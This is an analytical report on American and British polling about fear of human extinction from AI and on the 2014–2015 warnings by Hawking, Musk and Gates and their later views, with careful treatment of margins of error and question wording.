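- In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction due to AI. This is a judgement about risk, so it may not match worry.
- 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Extinction is only one of the risks they may have had in mind.
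- About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reports from an AP-NORC poll. But most people in both parties consider it important for the government to keep AI under human control.
- CBS News found little difference between the parties in worry about AI acting on its own to harm people.

Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans in the first three results, but not in the fourth, which is about machines acting independently. Republicans may be about as wary as Democrats of a machine that nobody controls, but less inclined to think that AI as a whole is dangerous or that companies should slow down. The Public First poll of the same month only partly fits this idea. The Blaze reports that Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain", but 26% of Harris voters saw a "significant" risk, compared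 with 17% of Trump voters.

### Age, use of AI and sex

In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Much of this gap had little to do with AI, because when YouGov asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, 62% of the younger group and 29% of the older group were concerned. Younger people were also more likely to worry about climate change, asteroids, acts of God and alien invasion. Nuclear weapons and world war were the only threats for which age made no difference.

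Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. Young members of opt-in panels are especially likely to give implausible answers, as Pew found in its test with nuclear submarines. People who click at random will appear to worry about aliens far more often than sincere respondents, but not about nuclear war, which most people worry about anyway. Random clicking can't explain the whole gap, though. If about half of the answer options count as "concerned", even a group of only random clickers would reach about 50%, and the figure for adults under 30 was 60%.

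The age gap on extinction may have narrowed since then, as CBS News found little difference by age on the related question about AI acting alone in September 2026. On AI in general, young Americans have become more negative. In March 2024, 36% of adults under 45 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 19% of older people, according to YouGov. By October 2026, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that jobs are part of the reason, so a young person's negative view of AI doesn't necessarily reflect worry about human extinction.

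People who used AI more also worried more, at least in 2023. YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Both groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. Age doesn't fully explain the difference either. Even if every frequent user had been under 30, we would expect 60% to be concerned based on their age alone, and many were older. However, these subgroups were small, and people who used AI often only a few months after ChatGPT's release were probably unusual in other ways.

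In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults, MarketingProfs reports. If about 10% of the sample claimed this much knowledge, as in YouGov's March 2024 poll, the 49% figure is based on about 110 people and has a margin of error of 9 points. People who say they know a great deal about AI may not have studied it, so the result doesn't show whether worry is related to education.

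Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people hostile to it. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Regular users may take AI's abilities more seriously, and so both expect more from it and see more to fear.

Sex seems to matter much less. The 20,810 responses from April 2023 showed no obvious difference between men and women in worry about extinction. Clearer Thinking found that women were slightly more concerned about AI in general than men were, and that more spiritual people were slightly more concerned than others. Together, the demographic characteristics in its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Using them to guess how concerned a stranger was would typically get only about 4% closer to the truth than guessing the national average.

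## Whether people think of it unprompted and rank it above other problems

Nearly all the results so far come from questions that mentioned AI. When a pollster raises the idea that AI could end humanity, respondents only have to judge it. An open question about what could cause human extinction is a harder test, because respondents must already connect AI with extinction and think of it without help. They can't give that answer just by agreeing with a statement or clicking at random.

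Open questions also miss some people who take the danger seriously. A person may not think of it when answering, even though they would find it plausible if reminded, or may leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the question asks for three causes, someone who considers AI the fourth most likely won't name it. Naming AI also doesn't show how seriously a person takes the danger, since they may think it almost certain to kill everyone or may have added it only to complete a list of three.

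### From 7% to 34% in the United States

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans an open question five times since December 2022. Respondents list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who names AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the danger, but the answer "technology" does not count. Each survey has about 300 participants from the opt-in panel Prolific.

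For 300 people, the margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 5.7 percentage points. For a change between two surveys, the formula becomes:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / 300 + p₂(1 − p₂) / 300)

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares who named AI in the earlier and the later survey.

| Survey | Named AI | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
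| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | 5.5 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 6.3 points |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 7.2 points |

The increase from 7% to 12% barely exceeds the margin of error. If 21 people named AI in the first survey and 36 in the second, two fewer in the second would have put the change within the margin. The increase from 12% to 15% is within the margin, and the last two increases exceed it. The total rise of 27 points is more than four times its margin of about 6 points, so chance can't explain it.

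These margins are only a rough guide because the participants are volunteers, and the Observatory itself calls the method rough. Some participants evidently did not take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves, so the Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. Carelessness probably does less harm here than in a multiple-choice poll, since someone who types the first thing that comes to mind is unlikely to type "AI" unless the idea is already familiar. However, participants in 2026 could easily have had a chatbot write their answers, which hardly anyone was doing in December 2022. A chatbot would probably list AI, and this could have exaggerated the rise.

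The Observatory suspects that the latest increase came from faster progress in AI and from news coverage of out-of-control AI systems in the summer of 2026. It also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years. The figures fit this, since they rose 10 points in less than a year after rising 9 points in twenty months. But each of these changes has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the acceleration is much less certain than the rise itself.

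### Only three places on the list

When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result, readers objected that people may know about the danger from AI but think three other dangers are more likely. The reply was that this would seldom matter, because very few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and the overwhelming majority gave three answers. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters such as earthquakes. Like the Observatory's sample, this one came from Prolific, but it was almost five times as large,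 and Rethink Priorities weighted it to match the British population by age, education, vote and other characteristics.

Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Rethink Priorities treats this finding with caution. One possible explanation it offers is that these voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left room for AI among their three choices.

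The British figure is lower than the 15% of Americans who named AI a few months earlier, and the gap is larger than the sampling error. This does not show that Americans were more aware, because the Observatory also counted "computers", while Rethink Priorities counted only AI and robots. Weighting may also have lowered the British result.

When YouGov showed British adults a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% chose AI or robots. That is nearly double the 9%, even though YouGov's respondents mostly chose only two causes, which should have lowered every figure. Climate change did fall, to 38%. Apparently some people find extinction from AI plausible only when a pollster suggests it, or are willing to choose it only when seeing it on the list makes it seem a respectable answer.

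A poll of 2,444 American adults that Rethink Priorities conducted in April 2023 provides weak evidence for the second possibility. 9% said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, while respondents guessed, on average, that 18% of other Americans would say the same. People who are embarrassed by a belief may still attribute it to others, so the true share could be higher than 9%. But respondents may instead have overestimated how many others held the belief.

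The same poll asked respondents to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last among the five specific threats with 4%, behind pandemics with 8%. About 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, while Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which again suggests that other threats drew answers away from AI. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war and 9% from AI would have chosen nuclear war, so the 4% does not show that nearly everyone else dismissed AI.

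The 4% is also far below the 46% of Americans who told YouGov in the same month that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Opinion can't have changed much within a month, so differences in the questions and samples must explain nearly all of the gap. Many people were willing to call AI a danger to humanity, but few ranked it first or mentioned it unprompted.

### Where AI ranks among political issues

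People can also name AI as a threat to humanity without wanting politicians to prioritize it over other problems. Jain reports that only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll of May and June 2026 put AI among their top two issues.

In the same poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. They make up a third of the 6% who ranked AI in their top two, so the rest must have had other reasons, such as jobs. About 7% of voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked it.

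One possible explanation is that voters could choose only two issues, during a period of rising prices and war with Iran. Polls that let people rate each issue separately find much more interest in AI. In October 2026, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the congressional elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

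| Poll (US, 2026) | What people had to do | AI | Economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, June | Name the most important issue in their own words | At most 6% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, October | Rate each issue as "very important" or less | 44% | 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Say whether it should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% (new laws on AI) | About 80% |
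| AP Voter Poll, November | Say whether it was a "crucial" factor in their vote | About 25% | – |

The first row comes from a Napolitan News Service (2026) survey of 2,000 voters. It had no category for AI, so any answers about AI were presumably among the 6% filed under "other". The third row comes from AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. The last comes from a survey of about 100,000 voters in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). About nine in ten of those voters called the cost of living "crucial" or "major", which is a broader category than "crucial" alone.

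The format of the question therefore explains much of the difference between 6% and 44%, but not why AI still ranks eleventh out of 16 issues when voters can call all of them very important. AI also ranks low outside the United States. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

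All these polls asked about AI in general, and some of the interest they found has little to do with human survival. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the elections, 42% of voters said that limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). People who object to data centres often mention their noise and energy use. But rankings may understate worry about AI and jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. If so, some voters who choose "the economy" are partly worried about AI. Rankings seem unlikely to hide a fear of extinction in the same way.

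### Shallow belief, powerlessness or distance

People who agree that extinction is likely only because a pollster has just mentioned it have no reason to think of it when they rank political issues. Rethink Priorities said its poll might have recorded such "pseudo-opinions". The same poll found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. The other 28% worried at least a fair amount, while 46% of YouGov's respondents in the same month were concerned about AI ending humanity. If the two samples were alike, at least 18% of Americans were concerned about extinction without worrying much about AI from day to day.

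But a low ranking doesn't prove that a belief is shallow. People have argued publicly about climate change for decades, and British people name it as a possible cause of extinction more often than anything else. Yet only 1% of American voters called it the most important issue in the Napolitan survey, and in Pew's it came below AI, with 41%. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* describes a Gallup poll in which it came last of 11 issues. Americans who consider nuclear war the most likely end of humanity don't usually choose a candidate mainly over nuclear weapons either. People seem to separate threats to the species from the problems they expect an election to settle.

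They may also feel that they can do nothing about AI. Rethink Priorities found that people who worried about AI in their daily lives tended to expect it to do more harm than good. Worry was more strongly related to this expectation than to the belief that AI might cause extinction. One explanation it suggests is that people dwell on dangers they can prepare for, such as losing a job, and put the others out of their minds. Another is that a question about good and harm covers every complaint people have about AI.

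People who feel powerless over AI still seem to think the government can influence it. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that about seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter limits on AI development. Few people would give these answers if they thought politicians could do nothing. However, neither question asked what people would give up in return. AP also found that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so voters who care a great deal about human survival may see no way to vote on that issue and choose a party based on prices instead.

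Distance in time is probably the better explanation. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% thought so for the next ten. More than half of those who thought extinction at least this likely within 50 years therefore expected it to come after the first ten. Voters also give low priority to other slow or abstract problems. The American government now spends more on interest on its debt than on defence, but only 13% of voters put debt and government spending among their top three issues in an October 2026 poll, compared with 46% for inflation. In *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026), the opinion researcher Karlyn Bowman says that everyone feels rising prices, whereas people do not think about government debt in their daily lives.

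Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly argue that the danger from AI remains theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion, because polls gave little warning of how badly the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 would hurt the Republican Party. If he is right, AI's current ranking is a poor guide to how voters would rank it after a serious accident. Voters cannot learn from experiencing extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to make it seem real.

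None of these polls tests the explanation directly. A direct test would have to compare how people who expect extinction in five years rank AI with how people who expect it in fifty years do.

### Which dangers move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction only with other dangers from AI, so it could not rank below problems such as inflation and war. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted to find messages that would get the public to demand AI regulation. They take the danger of extinction seriously, but they also had a case to make in their paper, that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead.

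The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. They picked the most and least compelling messages as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

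Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group.

The test shows only how the messages compared with each other, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. It is also easier to say that a message would make you sign a petition than to sign one. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a danger. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health, and a poorly chosen message about extinction could have pulled down the average for existential risk.

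Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people respond to messages about AI.

The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits the study's own findings poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and messages about children did well even though focus groups associated the theme with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Personal experience is a more convincing explanation, but it can't mean only a threat to oneself. People without children ranked the messages about children second, and some of the strongest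 responses to the messages about jobs came from people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired. It may be enough that people can easily picture the harm happening to someone they know.

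## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said

Hawking, Musk and Gates made five well-known statements about the dangers of AI between May 2014 and January 2015. The statements differ on what might go wrong, how soon, and what anyone should do about it, but commentators who trace public fear of AI to the three men often write as if they had issued a single warning.

### Hawking's article and BBC interview

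The first statement was an article in The Independent, a British newspaper, on 1 May 2014. In *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of the science-fiction film *Transcendence* to argue that people should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as fiction. Hawking's co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who had co-written a textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They began by saying that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that creating it would be the biggest event in human history. They warned that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

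They warned that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might later throw many people out of work. Further ahead, machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good, who proposed it in 1965. Such machines might outwit human researchers and leaders. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They compared humanity's lack of preparation to hearing that aliens will arrive in a few decades and promising to leave the lights on. They complained mainly that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

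Hawking's more famous words come from an interview of 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and was trying out a new system that predicted which word he wanted next. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he gave the warning while answering a question about this system. He said that primitive AI had already proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, who evolve slowly, would be unable to compete. The earlier article describes the same mechanism, but the widely quoted sentence from the interview leaves out the benefits and the call for research.

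Hawking had held this view for at least 13 years. In September 2001, the website KurzweilAI.net learned that the press had misreported his remarks to the German magazine *Focus* and asked him for the original. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) records his argument that genetic engineering could improve human beings, but the results would take about 18 years to appear, whereas computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would double in speed 12 times, becoming about 4,000 times faster, before the first genetically improved children grew up. Hawking saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over, and he wanted scientists to connect human brains directly to computers.

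He repeated the comparison almost word for word in a Financial Times interview, quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. The comparison has an obvious gap, because a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent. A machine that runs the same program 4,000 times faster gives the same answers sooner. The idea of machines that improve their own design fills part of this gap, but only if machines become good enough at AI research to start the process.

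### Musk's tweets and his answer at MIT

Musk's best-known tweet about AI dates from 3 August 2014, though some accounts give 2 August, probably because of time zones. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but said this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both tweets, though neither mentions the robots in its title.

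On 24 October, Musk spoke at an event for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the AI field and whether the technology was close to ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he answered neither question. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He compared AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon and is sure he can control it.

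Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) gives nearly the same wording. But in the version published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, Musk says that "increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight. This changes a statement of Musk's own inclination into a claim about scientific opinion.

Musk had also invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build a machine that could think like a person, and he told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on what was happening in AI. He spoke less about AI's benefits than Hawking did. In January 2015, he said AI would probably help most with drudgery and mentally boring tasks, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

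### Gates on Reddit

Gates was replying to a Reddit user who had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic would help. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported his reply the same day, 28 January 2015. He did not address encryption, but wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

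The questioner used the word "existential", and Gates did not repeat it. He was mostly cheerful about technology in the rest of the session. Design News (2015) quotes him predicting great progress in computer vision, speech and translation within ten years, and robots that could pick fruit or move hospital patients.

| | What might go wrong | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | Machines redesign themselves and overtake humans | "Not-too-distant future" | Research how to avoid the risks |
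| Musk | People fail to control AI, probably the biggest existential threat | No date | Consider regulatory oversight |
| Gates | AI becomes intelligent enough to be a concern | Some decades after it takes over many jobs | Manage the first phase well |

These are also different kinds of claim. Hawking described something that could happen, Musk ranked AI against other existential threats, and Gates said he was concerned. None of them gave a probability in these statements. Musk's ranking does not imply a high probability, because someone who thinks every existential threat is remote can still consider one the biggest.

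### How three statements became one

Within days of Gates's reply, journalists began to group him with Hawking and Musk. Quartz ran a headline saying that Gates had joined the other two in calling AI "scary", a word he had not used in his answer. The Week's *Bill Gates* described AI as "a threat to humans" but omitted his view that AI would be harmless at first and become a concern only after a few decades.

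The clearest case is Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* (2015). It quotes the start of Gates's reply correctly, but then continues the quotation with Musk's words from MIT about the biggest existential threat. The title is based on the words Gates never wrote. Readers would have believed that two of the world's richest men had independently reached the same extreme conclusion in the same words.

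The three men's warnings were not independent. Gates said he agreed with Musk, and Musk was recommending Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues in it that machines surpassing humans in general intelligence could cause a catastrophe unless people manage their development properly. Musk had read the book before its American release on 1 September 2014, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reports that he also recommended a book on the subject by James Barrat.

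The book does not explain Hawking's view. His 2001 remarks came long before it, and his article with Russell, published four months before the American release, cites Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge instead. Bostrom may still have influenced the article in other ways, since it names his Future of Humanity Institute among the few places doing serious research.

### The open letter of January 2015

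In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed a much milder document, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It followed a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, organised by the institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. The document calls for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence repeats one in Hawking's article nearly word for word.

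*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. They included the president of the main association of AI researchers, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Russell, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported that Musk gave $10 million on 15 January for the research the letter called for.

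The letter made the subject scientifically respectable, but a signature is weak evidence that someone feared extinction. The Week reports that, days before Gates's reply, Horvitz said he "fundamentally" did not believe that AI presented any great risks. A person could support the research agenda without worrying about human survival. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who also signed, explains in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* that the agenda ranged from the economic effects of AI to proving mathematically that a system has certain properties.

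### The critics

*Popular Science* attacked the warnings most directly. Its article *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mocked Hawking, Musk and Gates as a "dream team" for people afraid of robots, and contrasted them with "genuine A.I. researchers". The magazine's interviewees included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. It concluded that such researchers gave superintelligence a low priority, and that nobody should let unsupported comments from Gates or anyone else persuade them otherwise. It also pointed out that Vicarious, the company Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI, was doing nothing about superintelligence.

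None of the three was an AI researcher, but Russell was, and he had co-written the article with Hawking. Lack of expertise is therefore a much stronger objection to a tweet than to the article. The researchers' reassurance was also mainly about timing, and they hardly disagreed with Gates about that. Walsh expected AI that could threaten society to take another 30 or 40 years, while Gates thought AI would become a concern some decades after a first phase that had barely begun. The reassurance did not last. By June 2025, according to ControlAI, Bengio was saying that humanity was "basically playing Russian roulette" if it continued on its current path.

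Defenders of the warnings replied that AI scientists were concerned too. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. On average, they gave an 8% chance of an "existential catastrophe" if someone built AI that could do most human jobs. They rated "on balance good" the most likely outcome, at 40%.

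The 8% average suggests that outsiders were not the only people who took the danger seriously, but it does not show how many scientists did, because a few very high answers can raise an average. Muehlhauser himself warned against relying heavily on such surveys, because people who build AI are not experts in long-term forecasting. If he is right, his point weakens both the survey and the objection that Hawking, Musk and Gates lacked the right expertise.

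Walsh made a different criticism, that Hawking and Musk were appealing to an ancient fear that our creations will destroy us, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. That may help explain why journalists and readers found the warnings gripping, but it doesn't show that the warnings were wrong, since an old fear may come true. Shelley's monster also takes revenge on its maker, whereas the argument that AI could end humanity doesn't depend on malice, as Muehlhauser pointed out. Walsh's criticism fits Musk's choice of words better than it fits this argument, since Musk talked about demons, the film *Terminator* and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

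### What they said later

Hawking's last major statements before his death in March 2018 were more balanced than the BBC quotation. At a technology conference in Portugal in 2017, he said that effective AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation, and that "we just don't know". The Week's *Stephen Hawking* reports that the dangers he listed included autonomous weapons and new ways for a few people to oppress the many, both of which depend on how people use AI. He also praised European plans for regulation.

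Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started his own AI company, xAI, which makes the Grok models. He warned about AI for most of that time. In 2017, he told American state politicians that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and asked for regulation before it was too late. The legal scholar Ryan Calo replied that talk of an existential threat distracted people from the benefits of AI and the problems it was already causing.

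Musk, who heads an AI company, has given odds since at least February 2025, when he put the chance of a good outcome at about 80% and the chance of annihilation at 20%. A month later, he told Senator Ted Cruz that killer robots were 10% to 20% likely to annihilate humanity within five to ten years. American adults gave a similar figure in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 15%.

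Reports differ on whether Musk repeated the estimate to The Economist in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) says he did. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), a Chinese report, says the interviewer asked whether the risk of killer robots destroying human civilisation was still 10% to 20%, and Musk did not deny it. It is safer to say that he accepted the figure than that he repeated it.

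His advice has changed more. In 2014 he wanted oversight, but in the 2026 interview he saw no way to stop AI and thought that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one. He preferred to "look on the bright side", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*, and expected "incredible abundance for all". Two months later, when asked at a conference in Los Angeles whether we would all be dead within ten years, he joked that we will all die one day anyway, as Dünya's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) reports. But he also warned that the danger would grow without better safety measures, and proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's models before release.

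Gates has moved back and forth on the danger of AI. In March 2023, he wrote that AI systems might run out of control, and in May he signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Two months later, Fortune (2023) described him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. Someone can take a danger seriously and still think people exaggerate it, but a casual reader would have struggled to tell what Gates believed. In January 2026, his main concern was people misusing the technology. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that terrorists could use open-source AI to design a biological weapon, which he considered a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

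Gates's most pessimistic statements date from August 2026. In his essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) predicted that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. He told the news site Axios that, on the current course, there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). The harms he listed included lost jobs, cyberattacks and damage to human relationships, so this is not a forecast of extinction. But he has also revised the timetable he gave on Reddit. He told the technology news site GeekWire that he used to think of losing control of AI as a problem for "many years from now", but was no longer convinced. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he doesn't expect anyone to produce one.

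In September, Gates compared AI to the arrival of aliens, much as Hawking and his co-authors had in 2014, and urged governments to unite as they do in films about alien invasions. The Straits Times' *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026) reports that his foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years to give more people access to AI.

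## Whether warnings change public opinion

Some commentators claim that Hawking, Musk and Gates made the public afraid of AI. They are describing an elite cue, a statement by a prominent person that people use as a shortcut in forming their own opinion. Few people have time to work out whether machines could escape human control, but someone who admires Hawking can assume there is reason to worry because a person that intelligent is worried. Unlike an argument, a cue can persuade people who don't know the speaker's reasons.

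The claim is true only if people heard the warnings, trusted the speakers, and changed their opinions afterwards, and if at least some of that change would not have happened without the three men. The warnings could still be one cause among several.

### What people had heard by 2015

The press did cover the warnings. Krakovna (2015) wrote in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* that the media "relentlessly" focused on the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Gates. CBS News (2016) even joked about the warnings in a poll that asked 1,021 Americans where they would hide from a robot army. Stephen Hawking's house was one of the options, and 3% chose it, compared with 32% who chose the nearest military base.

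Many people were paying little attention to AI, however. The Monmouth University Polling Institute interviewed 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, about two months after Gates's reply on Reddit. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 53% had heard a little, and 35% had heard nothing. Three in ten did not know the term "artificial intelligence". A large share of Americans probably missed the warnings, although Monmouth did not ask about them, and a person could have seen a headline about Hawking without otherwise following AI.

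Evidence on whether people trusted the three men is even thinner. In a web poll reported in Tellwut's *Results* (2015), 68% of about 1,640 voters were familiar with Hawking, and 53% thought people should pay attention to his warnings, while 12% did not. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because anyone on the site could vote and the question reminded them of Hawking's "exceptional track record" in science. On an earlier question in the same poll, which did not name Hawking, only 41% believed scientists' warnings that developing AI into robots is dangerous, and 42% were not sure. Some voters evidently thought Hawking deserved a hearing although they were not already convinced of the danger.

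### Worry without a starting point

In the 2015 Monmouth poll, 44% of Americans were worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 16% who were very worried and 28% who were somewhat worried. Accounts of public fear of AI often cite this figure first, but it can't be used by itself to judge the effect of the warnings, because Monmouth had not asked the question before the three men spoke. Worry could have doubled in the previous year, or it could have been at 44% for decades.

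The closest thing to an earlier measurement is a broader question about whether computers with artificial intelligence would do more good or more harm to society. The firm Cambridge Reports asked it in 1987, and Monmouth repeated it.

| | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| About equal harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
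| Worried about a threat to the human race | – | 44% | 55% |

Nearly as many Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in 1987 as in 2015. Optimism fell by 9 points over those 28 years, but the group expecting equal harm and good grew instead. If warnings had turned large numbers of people against AI, the share expecting more harm than good should have risen more, unless hostility had fallen a long way in between and then recovered. The warnings may still have made people more afraid of extinction without changing their overall opinion of AI, and the 2023 results show that the two can change separately.

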